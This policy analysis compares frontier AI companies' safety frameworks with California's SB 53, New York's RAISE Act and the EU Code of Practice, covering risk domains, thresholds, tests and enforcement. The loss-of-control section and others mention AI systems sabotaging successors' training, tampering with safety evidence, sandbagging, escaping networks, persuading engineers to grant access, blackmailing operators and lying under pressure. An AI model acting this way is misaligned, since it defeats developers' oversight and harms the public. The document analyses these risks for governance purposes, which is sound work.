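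Meta's first framework, from February 2025, had a more concrete entry under cybersecurity, which covered widespread economic damage from scams that a model runs from start to finish, such as months-long romance scams. If the model takes a victim's money this way, that is theft by false pretense, and it requires no hacking.

Developers' other thresholds probably cover some of these crimes, though developers may assume they cover all of them. A model that steals by breaking into banks should trip a cyber threshold, and a model that disobeys its operators and blackmails one of them should trip a loss-of-control threshold. But if a model's owner orders it to make money and it does so by deceiving thousands of pensioners over the phone, it might not trip either threshold, because it isn't hacking anything or disobeying its owner.

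A developer could fix this fairly easily. It could add a test in which an agent with a bank account and a phone line has a week to obtain money from simulated victims, and then estimate how much many copies could steal. Or it could explain why it considers the risk immaterial. A developer that does neither is exposed if an attorney general asks how it identifies a risk that the statute names.

### Can anyone measure loss of control?

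The table's "threshold" entries for loss of control refer to very different things. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described advanced autonomous behaviour as a novel threat for which assessment methods were still evolving, and the variation among the frameworks is consistent with that description.

Anthropic's threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity" for pursuing goals on their own and for subterfuge. Together, these traits must make it plausible that the systems could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. For now, Anthropic mainly has in mind models working inside AI companies, where they could tamper with their successors' training or with the evidence about their safety.

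Two of these conditions are about how people use the model, so Anthropic could cross the threshold without training anything new, by giving an existing model access to more of its systems. It makes sense to count access as part of the danger, since a capable model without it can't sabotage much. But the threshold is an awkward basis for an EU tier, which must be measurable and defined by capabilities, and the policy doesn't set a score for moderate subterfuge.

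When a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic mainly commits to describing its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. It recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that its systems won't commit such sabotage. Anthropic expects to make that argument for its own systems but doesn't guarantee it will.

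Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework described levels of situational awareness and stealth at which the company could no longer rule out a model seriously damaging human control. The company called this approach exploratory. Version 3.1 merged misalignment with automated AI research, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis. The two overlap, since a research agent has some of the best opportunities for sabotage. But a threshold built around research may miss a model that escapes from a customer's network without having done any AI research.

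OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for loss of control. OpenAI studies autonomous replication, the undermining of safeguards and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests) as research categories. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. This makes some sense because escaping from a computer system usually takes hacking, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face demonstrated. But a cybersecurity trigger would miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at persuading an engineer to grant it access.

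Meta says the current version of its framework, released alongside a safety report on its Muse Spark model, adds a section on loss of control. The company defines catastrophic outcomes in each of its three domains and derives its thresholds from them. Microsoft covers loss of control partly through a category for advanced autonomy, and Amazon's framework doesn't cover it.

xAI has used an actual number. Its August 2025 framework allowed it to deploy a model that was dishonest in less than half of its answers on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. The December version also promised quantitative thresholds. But honesty is a tendency, and the EU Code lets developers consider tendencies only in addition to capabilities. The August limit was also remarkably loose, since a model that lied in 49% of the tests would have passed.

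xAI's limit for malicious use had a similar problem. In August 2025 the company required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. This measures how well the safeguards work, and a model that could answer every question about nerve agents could still meet the limit by refusing 96% of them. If a model answered exactly 1 in 20 and each attempt were independent, a user who tried 20 phrasings would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

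### Why a company keeps two documents

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported on 19 December that Anthropic was the first major developer to set out how it would comply with SB 53. In its announcement, Anthropic said the compliance framework would cover SB 53 and other regulations. Its Responsible Scaling Policy would stay voluntary and reflect its view of best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law.

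| | Voluntary policy | Compliance framework |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered only here | Automated AI research | Cyberattack, radiological and nuclear weapons, manipulation |
| Scale of harm | Existential threats, destabilised global systems | Statutory definitions |
| Who can hold the company to it | Its board and trustees, with some outside review | Regulators, including California's Attorney General |

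Anthropic split the two partly because, it says, it wants to keep the voluntary policy to the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and not expand it "to address every obligation we face". The compliance framework can then change as the law adds requirements. The December announcement said that framework covered cyber offence, CBRN, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic's description also included harmful manipulation, which only the EU Code requires developers to cover.

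There is probably also a legal reason, although Anthropic doesn't state it. A company that promised in its legal framework to stop even the best-resourced attackers from stealing its models would risk a state penalty if it failed. In a voluntary document, it can describe the same aim as a goal. Anthropic does this in its safety roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments" but targets against which it will publicly grade its progress.

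The separation may not hold up in court. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and much of the voluntary policy fits that description. An attorney general could argue that calling the policy voluntary doesn't exempt it. Anthropic could reply that it has publicly identified which document is its framework under the Act, and a court would probably accept this unless the compliance framework lacked substance. Either way, the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk should apply to both documents.

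Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers can't quietly abandon their safety commitments as competition intensifies, but the law protects the public much less when a company keeps a commitment out of its legal framework. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, for example, is in its voluntary policy, so the state might have nothing to enforce if the company failed to carry out the plans attached to that threshold.

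OpenAI has a similar arrangement but describes its two documents as more closely connected. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the law, while the Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts of it to SB 53 and the EU Code. xAI's December document combined policy and compliance, which is simpler to read but makes it easier for a regulator to treat every threshold in it as binding.

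### What systematic comparisons found

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records which elements appear in twelve companies' policies. All twelve had provisions on accountability and on updating the policy. Nine covered how often to run evaluations, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven covered drawing out a model's full abilities in tests. Of the seven developers in the table above, only xAI had no provisions on how often to run evaluations or on drawing out abilities, and neither xAI nor Amazon set conditions for halting development.

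These counts show whether an element is present, so a vague sentence can count the same as a detailed procedure. Some entries are also out of date. METR compared version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised at the time to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Under version 3.4, Anthropic commits to delay development only in certain situations that depend on its competitors, such as when it has a clear lead, and says it would "strongly consider" pausing in others. METR's entry for Meta was written before Meta added its section on loss of control.

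The Future of Life Institute compared developers' thresholds in the November 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. It listed five for Anthropic, covering CBRN weapons, AI research and autonomy. Anthropic replaced all five when it rewrote its framework in February 2026. The Index also noted that Anthropic was unsure how to choose a specific threshold for one level, and shared its list of worrying CBRN capabilities only with selected organisations. That criticism still applies to version 3.4 of the framework, which says the company can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

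In late 2025, SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They depend on how closely a framework should resemble those used in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and a developer could fairly object that AI has far less accident data to work with. But SaferAI also found that even the best companies fell well short of the 52% they would have scored by adopting the best existing practice among their competitors on every criterion, and this gap doesn't depend on comparisons with other industries.

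Two of SaferAI's main complaints were that companies rarely had a systematic way to find unknown risks and rarely quantified the risk they would tolerate. The first is becoming less true, at least on paper. The EU Code requires signatories to search for risks beyond the four it names, and xAI's June 2026 framework commits the company to continuously evaluating whether new risk domains have become serious enough to include. The newer texts have changed less on the second complaint. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument", and its biological threshold depends on "serious potential for catastrophic damages", but it doesn't attach a probability to either.

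In an academic study from April 2025, Lily Stelling, Mick Yang and colleagues compared the third draft of the EU Code with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the draft's safety and security measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies, but they warned that this didn't indicate legal compliance. The Commission published the final Code that July, and most of the large developers have since rewritten their frameworks.

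## What do the texts leave to developers?

Two developers can name the same risk domain and still treat the same model differently, because each must also choose a threat scenario, a threshold, a test, a rule for reading the results, a safeguard and a level of risk it will accept. The state laws require developers to describe most of these choices. The EU Code sets conditions on all of them but lets developers set nearly every number.

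| Decision | State laws | EU Code, for its four named risks | What the developer still chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | No express duty to write one | "Appropriate" scenarios for each risk | Attackers, targets, methods and number of scenarios |
| Threshold | Describe the thresholds it uses | Measurable tiers, at least one not yet reached | Where each tier begins |
| Test | Describe how it assesses thresholds | State-of-the-art, reproducible tests | Tasks, computing budget, number of trials |
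| Evidence of crossing | No rule | A safety margin | Size of the margin, treatment of unclear results |
| Safeguard | Describe how it applies safeguards | Safeguards that withstand attempts to defeat them | Which safeguards to use |
| Acceptable risk | No duty to set a limit | Release only if the risk is acceptable | What counts as acceptable |

### "Approaches", "handles" and "justify"

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" its thresholds and nine other topics, including safeguards and outside testing. This wording sets no minimum, since a company that does without outside testing still has an approach to it. The Illinois General Assembly used the same verb.

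New York's law requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. "Handles" suggests doing something about the problem, so a company that does no outside testing would find it harder to argue that it complies in New York than in California. The demand for detail probably matters more, because the state can penalise a company for failing to publish "a compliant document", and one vague sentence about a biological threshold is hardly detailed. But a company can also describe a lax threshold in detail. New York's new AI office may eventually clarify the standard, since it has broad rulemaking authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

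The EU Code requires signatories to "describe and justify" how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and to give the AI Office a detailed justification for each model they release. An American attorney general can ask whether a company described its approach and followed it. Because it receives these justifications, the AI Office can also challenge the company's reasoning.

The Office doesn't have to approve the justification before release. Under the European Commission's final text, it receives the justification by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full test results can follow up to 15 business days later.

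### The scenario and the threshold

A threat scenario specifies who attacks, whom they target and how. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological attackers into novices with basic scientific training, people with roughly a master's degree, expert teams with laboratories, and state programmes. A developer that writes scenarios only about novices has little reason to test how much its model helps the other three groups.

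The state laws don't mention scenarios, although a developer can hardly connect a capability to mass casualties without imagining one. The Code requires scenarios for every risk on a signatory's list but lets the signatory decide how many to write and how detailed to make them, provided they are "appropriate". Its glossary defines that word as suitable and necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risk, which gives the AI Office some basis to object if a signatory writes only one convenient scenario.

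Developers also use different measures to define thresholds. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could reach OpenAI's High level for cyberattack, which depends on capability, without reaching the threshold in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which depended on added harm. The state laws accept both kinds of threshold. The Code lets a developer include estimates of harm in a tier, but the tier must also specify capabilities.

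### How to read a test result

The state laws leave the choice of test entirely to the developer. The Code requires tests with sound methods, results that apply outside the laboratory, and enough detail for others to reproduce them. It also requires qualified testers and adequate computing power, but it doesn't specify how much.

A model's test result can depend on how many tokens (small units of text) testers let it process. Anterola and colleagues discuss a test in which a model tries to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Performance rose by up to 59% when testers raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 100 million, with no sign of levelling off. A developer that tests with a low limit may place a model below a threshold that it would exceed for an attacker who uses more tokens.

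Test results can also leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. If a threshold began at 25%, the state laws would let a company treat the model as below it until the model is shown to be dangerous, or as above it until the model is shown to be safe.

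The Code's safety margin favours the second company. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) describes such a margin as a buffer between the worst plausible failures and the level of unacceptable risk, similar to those used in other fields of safety engineering. But AI developers have little data for choosing the margin's size compared with bridge engineers, who can draw on long experience with steel.

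Anterola and colleagues propose a shared numerical rule for strengthening safeguards once the lower end of the estimated range for the chance of completing the network attack is above zero. They want to prevent one lucky attempt from triggering the rule, but it still could, because their statistical method puts the lower end above zero after a single success, no matter how many attempts failed.

### The safeguard and the acceptable risk

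None of the state laws prescribes a safeguard for a model that crosses a threshold, and none forbids its release. Any such rule comes from the developer's own framework. The Code requires developers to use safeguards that are robust against people trying to defeat them, and to test whether they work. It gives eight examples, from filtering training data to limiting access to vetted users, but doesn't require any particular one.

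The Code is more specific about theft. Signatories must protect their models against attackers including those comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. There is no similar description of how determined a user a developer's safeguards against misuse must withstand.

Finally, the texts leave developers to decide how much risk to accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers mostly use capability thresholds instead of stating the likelihood and severity of harm. The state laws set a minimum severity of harm but no probability. The Code requires developers to estimate both, but the estimates can be rough.

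Anterola and colleagues show how a developer could be more precise. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed and each success costs $2 million, the expected harm is $100 million. A model that doubles the success rate adds another $100 million. If safeguards cut the attackers' effective access to a tenth, the added harm falls to $10 million.

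They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in cyber harm. Bringing that below $1 billion a year would require cutting effective access to about 1.5% of the public level. They chose many of the inputs for illustration, and their starting figure for global cybercrime could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The result also doesn't show whether a model crosses the state laws' $1 billion floor, because that floor applies to a single incident and the estimate is a yearly total.

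The method is still useful because it makes assumptions explicit, so a regulator can dispute them. But it can't determine whether $10 million of added harm is acceptable, and neither the state laws nor the Code specifies this.

### One model, two biological thresholds

Two hypothetical large developers, Alder and Birch, both list biological weapons in their frameworks. Alder's threshold is any measurable help to a novice. Birch's is help that lets a novice complete every step of a biological attack, from choosing a pathogen to releasing it. Both have signed the EU Code and are about to release models with almost identical abilities. In tests, the models help biology graduates write better plans but give them little help in the laboratory.

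Alder treats its model as having crossed the threshold and adds the safeguards it promised in its framework. Birch finds its model below the threshold and releases it without them.

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages: planning, obtaining materials, enhancing the pathogen, preparing it for use, delivery, and avoiding detection. If, for illustration, a novice needed all six and had a 50% chance at each, the chance of completing them all would be about 1.6%. A model that made planning certain to succeed would double this risk to 3.1%, but the novice would still fail 97% of the time, so Birch's threshold would be far from being met.

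Both companies can satisfy the state laws. Each has described how it defines and assesses its threshold and has done what it promised in its framework. New York might require more detail from Birch, but it has no rule requiring Birch to lower its threshold. In Illinois, an auditor could find that both had complied.

Birch faces one serious legal objection. The laws refer to thresholds for identifying capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk, and a model can contribute materially to an attack without helping at every stage. An attorney general could argue that Birch's threshold is too high to identify such models. Birch would reply that the laws require it only to state the thresholds it uses. This reply would probably succeed if Birch had a reasoned case for treating partial help as immaterial. Birch would be in more trouble if it told the public that its model added no biological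 risk, because its own tests showed that the model improved novices' plans.

Alder has the greater legal exposure, because a state can penalise it for forgetting a safeguard that Birch never promised.

The Code would put harder questions to both. For Alder, the main ones are:

- **What counts as measurable?** With 20 people in each group, a trial would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. With 500 in each, it could detect less than 0.2. Alder could weaken its threshold without changing a word, simply by recruiting fewer people. The Code's standards for rigorous testing mention sample size and statistical power, so the AI Office could challenge a small trial.
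- **What comes next?** Alder's model has already reached its only threshold, so Alder must define a higher tier.

Birch has more to explain:

- **Why is help below the threshold acceptable?** The Code's definition of CBRN risk includes significantly lowering barriers in obtaining a weapon as well as in using it. Birch would have to justify ignoring a model that greatly helped with one stage.
- **Can it measure the threshold?** Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build and release a real weapon, and Anterola and colleagues found no agreed AI tests for preparing or delivering a pathogen. Birch would have to combine indirect tests, which calls for a wide safety margin.
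- **Has it considered other routes?** If a novice has three independent ways to obtain the materials, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 27%. Testing a single route would understate the danger.
- **When would its reasoning fail?** If Birch relies on laboratory work being difficult, it would have to name the conditions that could change this, such as the spread of automated laboratories that do the work for a customer.

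The AI Office might accept both sets of answers, because the Code doesn't specify the right level for a biological threshold. But Birch would find its threshold much harder to defend in Europe than in California, where it has no general duty to explain why it chose that level.

### Risks that neither list names

Under the state laws, a developer whose model calculates drug doses for 80 hospitals can leave out of its framework the risk that the model's mistakes kill 300 patients in a year. It also doesn't have to test for this risk or publish anything about it. The laws allow this because the deaths would not involve a weapon, a listed crime or a model acting against its users' instructions.

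California's legislature said in its findings that it hoped developers would take "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but the findings impose no duty. SB 53's duties add to existing ones rather than replace them, so a developer may still be liable under other laws for harms its framework omits. For example, a patient's family could still sue over a medical error.

A signatory of the Code must at least look for such a risk on the open track, because it is a risk to public health. The open track matters most for discrimination and privacy, because the four named risks barely refer to fundamental rights except under manipulation, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) observes.

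An incident can require a developer to reconsider a risk it omitted. Signatories must report a death or a breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights if their model led to it, even if the risk is not on their list. They must also consider such incidents when they search for risks. A developer that dismissed dosing errors in January would have to reconsider them after reporting in March that one had killed a patient. But if the hospital blamed its own software, the developer might never learn that its model was involved.

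### A voluntary threshold in a mandatory framework

Developers can also add thresholds that no law requires. Suppose the framework a company publishes under state law includes one threshold for automated AI research and another for election manipulation. The company promises that if a model crosses either one, it will stop using the model internally until outsiders have reviewed it. A model then crosses both, and the company keeps using it.

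When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it described the law as making companies "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks". On that reading, the company has broken the law twice. But the company could reply that the legal definition of a framework covers only catastrophic risks, so its other promises in the same document have no legal force.

A company is free to leave out a threshold for automated research, but if it includes one, breaking it would probably violate the law because the threshold helps to manage catastrophic risk. Faster research can outpace safeguards. A court would be less likely to enforce an election threshold, which has no obvious connection to mass casualties or property damage.

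A commitment worded as "we will stop using the model" is much easier to enforce than one worded as "we will consider stopping". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it remains legally unclear what counts under SB 53 as a violation of a company's own framework.

A company can remove a voluntary threshold. If the change is material, the company must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but the laws set no standard for the justification. Stating that competitors have no such threshold might be enough. Removing the threshold wouldn't excuse an earlier breach.

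The laws don't specify which version of its framework binds a company that has made a change but not yet published it. If the new version applied immediately, a company could drop a threshold, release a model the next day and tell the public four weeks later. The better reading is that the published version continues to bind until the company publishes the change, since the laws require a company to publish the same framework that it must follow.

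A voluntary threshold also has consequences under the EU Code, because signatories promise to follow their frameworks. At least once a year, they must check whether they have done so and record any failures. But the Code sets no fine for breaking a framework, so the Commission would probably have to show that a company had also breached the AI Act before fining it.

In a discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary of the statute, one commenter argued that the ban on misleading statements encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The reply was that the law also requires them to publish frameworks and risk assessments. This requirement answers the concern for the listed domains, but no state law requires a company to write anything about election manipulation.

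A penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's yearly revenue, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent. A public lawsuit over a broken safety promise could cost a company much more. The company can reduce that risk by keeping voluntary thresholds in a separate document, as Anthropic does for automated AI research.

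## Who can change the lists, and what changes are proposed?

Changing the lists of domains takes a new law in the American states and a revision of the Code in Europe, although officials in New York and Brussels can take some steps in the meantime. Both routes are slower than changing the thresholds themselves. A large developer can change its own thresholds at any time, provided it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days.

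### The state lists

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update three of the law's definitions. In AGORA's copy of the statute, these are "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who has to comply. The review does not cover "catastrophic risk", the definition that contains the prongs.

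This makes some sense, because a limit of 10^26 operations will go out of date as computing gets cheaper, while nerve gas will be as deadly in ten years as it is now. But the prongs also reflect judgements about how people will use models, and these can go out of date too. One such judgement is that a cyberattack belongs on the list only if the model acts without meaningful oversight.

The Department must assess evidence "relevant to the purposes of this chapter", so it could describe a new danger in its report. It can only recommend changes, even to the three definitions. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but the final law leaves that to the legislature.

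The Act lets California's Office of Emergency Services make regulations about incident reporting. The office can accept a federal reporting scheme in place of the state's if the federal requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. A federal scheme that left out chemical weapons would presumably fail that test, so the office can't easily use this power to shorten the list.

Adding a fourth prong therefore requires a bill. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), Californian bills ordinarily take effect the following January, unless legislators vote by a two-thirds majority to add an urgency clause that brings the date forward. A prong enacted in mid-2027 would normally bind developers from January 2028.

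New York gives its regulator more discretion. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act authorises the new office in the Department of Financial Services to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office probably can't use this power to add a domain, because a rule about election manipulation, for example, would not implement any existing provision.

The office could probably refine the existing domains, though. The Act does not define "expert-level" or "meaningful human oversight", so a regulator has to interpret them. For example, the office could adopt a rule that a gang does not exercise meaningful human oversight if it picks its victims and then leaves an agent alone for three days. More ransomware attacks would then fall under the autonomous crime prong. A developer could argue in court that the rule rewrites the statute, but the office would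 have a reasonable defence.

The office may also "consider" extra reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The Act's examples include information gathered after an incident and sending frameworks to the office. This power is the closest any of the state laws comes to a list that can be extended. The office might require developers to report how much their models help human hackers, a danger that the definition mostly leaves out. It would have a weaker case for requiring reports on manipulation, because the requirements must be consistent with the Act's purpose, and the only danger in the legislature's findings is catastrophic risk.

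From 2028, the New York office must also send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with any "recommended updates to this article". The article includes the definition of catastrophic risk, so the office can recommend adding a prong to that definition.

Illinois also lists the domains in its statute, so adding one takes an act of the General Assembly. Auditors, who start work there in 2028, may find that a company has handled a listed domain badly, but they can't add new domains.

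### The EU list

The four specified risks are listed in an appendix to the Code, so adding a fifth means revising the Code. Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of codes of practice "as appropriate", but sets no interval for them.

The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter urged the European Commission to present an updating mechanism together with the Code, with regular reviews, such as every two years. A two-year schedule would put the first review in July 2027. The chairs also wanted a way to make emergency updates that take effect immediately, but only in "very rare and exceptional cases".

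Between revisions, the AI Office can make a new risk hard to ignore, though it can't make it mandatory as cyber offence is. Signatories have to consider relevant information from the Office when they search for risks on the open track, and they have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with any guidance from the Office on the AI Act. If that guidance explained why AI-run financial fraud is specific to high-impact capabilities, a signatory could hardly drop fraud from its list on the ground that it isn't.

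The signatory would then have to assess fraud like any other risk on its list, though perhaps without capability tiers. A company that refused to consider fraud would risk a dispute with the Commission over Article 55, which requires it to assess systemic risks whether or not the Code lists them.

Unlike guidance, a formal revision that adds a fifth mandatory risk could give a reluctant signatory a reason to leave the Code, which companies sign voluntarily.

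### Proposals in California and New York

On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations that he had ordered in September through Executive Order N-9-26. According to Moses, he had asked for advice on independent verification, auditors placed inside companies, emergency shutdown and incident reporting, but not on which harms the law should cover.

The main proposals wouldn't add a kind of harm to the definition either. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), which announced the recommendations, proposes that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards. This could change the existing domains a great deal, because each developer now decides how much help with a biological weapon is too much. A baseline could fix that level, or at least require a threshold for every prong of the definition.

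The standards would also apply to all AI companies. If the standards covered the listed domains, a developer with $100 million in revenue, which currently needs no framework, might have to test for biological risk. Only the proposed power to cap recursive self-improvement goes beyond the list.

None of this has legal force yet. Governor-elect Becerra has promised to act quickly in January, but a bill without an urgency clause would probably not bind anyone before 2028.

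New York's proposal is more specific about procedure. Bill S10456, which Senator Gounardes introduced in May 2026, would require the new office to adopt regulations by 1 July 2028 requiring frameworks to meet minimum standards, "in order to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would have to review the regulations every year and, where necessary, update them to account for new science, more advanced models, critical safety incidents and gaps in the rules.

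S10456 would not change the three prongs, because it relies on the existing definition of catastrophic risk. But the office could impose many requirements within them, such as separate tests of novices and trained scientists or a minimum number of participants in an uplift trial. These requirements might make it unlawful for the developer in the last section to keep a biological threshold that begins only when a novice can complete every step of an attack.

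The office would also have to consider laws in other jurisdictions, which would probably include the EU's rules. It could adopt the EU's requirement for a tier that the model hasn't yet reached, but it couldn't add harmful manipulation as a domain, except where manipulation leads to a harm that the Act already covers. The bill's sponsor will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before New York's legislative term ends in December.

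### Proposals in Congress

Federal proposals could create a national list and could stop states from keeping or extending their own.

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of these proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026 as a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader package, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill uses the same limit of 10^26 operations as the state laws, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, and the same harm floor, according to PolicyRisk's online summary, *FRONTIER Act*. A federal list built on this floor would leave out most election manipulation, for the same reason that the state laws do.

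The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would add a standard for acceptable risk, which the state laws lack. Under the bill, risk mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk. For example, if a model's catastrophic risk came to ten expected deaths a year and the developer expected its medical research to save 50 lives a year, a simple comparison would make the risk acceptable. The standard appears to weigh benefits against catastrophic risk as a whole, so a very useful model might pass despite a serious danger in one domain.

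Rep. Obernolte's office says the bill would apply the same disclosure, audit and risk-reporting rules across the country, so that companies don't face different ones in each state. If those rules displaced the state laws, only Congress could add a prong. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

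A draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have overridden state laws more directly, for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would have barred states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That would probably have suspended all three state lists, and Illinois might not have begun enforcing its framework duty before the ban ended. The SAFE AI Act outline would instead let states go further than Congress.

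Anthropic's draft federal bill lists fewer risks than the state laws do, but it would give the government a stronger power, which is to block a model. According to Bot Mutiny, citing Politico, the list has only biological weapons, cyberattack and evading control, and the government could block a model only if the risk was imminent. The list omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as murder and extortion by an unsupervised model. If evaluators found that a model could soon help someone release nerve gas in a crowded station, the government would apparently have no ground for blocking it under the draft.

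The draft would also override some state AI laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that passing it could prevent stronger rules later. Anthropic described its proposals as "sensible policies". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company agreed to revise the draft after the criticism.

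State laws can also be challenged in court, without any action by Congress. Moses notes that a Justice Department task force on AI litigation is targeting California's laws, among others. A court ruling against SB 53 could remove its entire list of risk domains without replacing it.

### A fixed list or an extendable one?

Suppose researchers show in March 2027 that a frontier model can help a small group kill hundreds of people with cheap drones and ordinary explosives. The group chooses the targets and directs the attack. None of the state prongs or the EU's four specified risks clearly covers this case.

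| Text | Quickest official response | What developers would have to do | When a new domain could bind them |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The Department of Technology describes the danger in its next yearly report | Nothing | Normally January 2028, or earlier with a two-thirds vote |
| New York | The office requires reports on the danger | Report, if the rule survives a legal challenge | When the legislature amends the Act |
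| EU Code | The AI Office publishes information or guidance | Consider the danger in their search for risks | When a revised Code takes effect |

Developers might release several new models while California's legislature works on a bill. Legislatures can move faster when the politics allow it. New York replaced its whole definition of catastrophic harm about three months after Governor Hochul signed the original act, but she and lawmakers had already negotiated the changes.

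A fixed list has advantages over one that officials can extend. An uplift trial with hundreds of participants takes months to plan, and a company can't plan one for a domain that an official may add next week. Legislators also answer to voters for what they put on the list, which matters most for a domain like manipulation, where the regulator would be close to judging political speech. Officials who can add a domain can usually remove one too, so a governor hostile to regulation could have cyberattack removed from an extendable list without a legislative vote.

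*Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and her co-authors, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policies, and says the law should not be the "final chapter". But most of that evidence will concern dangers already on the list, because developers must publish assessments of catastrophic risk as the law defines it. California will therefore learn a good deal about biological weapons and very little about conventional attacks or manipulation. The EU is more likely to notice an unlisted danger, because signatories to its Code of Practice have to search for one and report serious incidents of any kind.

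How much freedom a regulator should have to add domains depends on what adding one would let it do. A power to require testing and reports on a new danger, perhaps expiring after a year unless the legislature confirms it, would produce the missing evidence at modest cost. Needlessly making a developer report on drones for a year would waste some staff time, but blocking the release of a finished model because an official added a domain last month could cost the developer billions of dollars.

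## Does naming domains limit developers' discretion?

Naming a domain limits what developers can leave out of their frameworks more than it limits what they do with their models. Since 2025, several developers have added risks that the state laws or the EU Code name, and OpenAI has restored one it had dropped. But when critics accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments, the arguments were mostly about wording the company had written itself.

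### The case that lists constrain developers

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report, John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. He also thinks it holds developers to their safety commitments.

A list of domains specifies what a developer's commitments must cover. Before 2025, a company could publish a framework that covered biological weapons but not loss of control over its models. In California today, a large developer would need evidence to defend that omission.

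Shared headings also make frameworks easier to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a document for regulators that covers the Code's four named risks, so a journalist can compare their passages on loss of control. The comparison is limited, because one company's second tier might be stricter than another's third.

The list will also help Illinois's auditors, who could otherwise check only whether a company had kept the promises it chose to make. With the list, they can also ask why the company's framework doesn't address a listed risk, such as extortion by an unsupervised model.

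In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and her co-authors describe SB 53 as leaving the design of safety practices to companies, which have much of the technical expertise, while government bodies verify what the companies claim. They also think California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. On this account, a list of domains constrains developers only to the extent that someone can check what they write about each one. One of the report's writers now works at the state office that receives incident reports, and another works at Anthropic.

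### The case that they don't

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accepts that SB 53 makes companies legally accountable for their own commitments, but argues that this is a weak constraint because companies also choose them. ARI points out that the law allows a developer to announce that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. SB 53 also doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that it discovers in a model people are already using. A company can drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing an updated policy.

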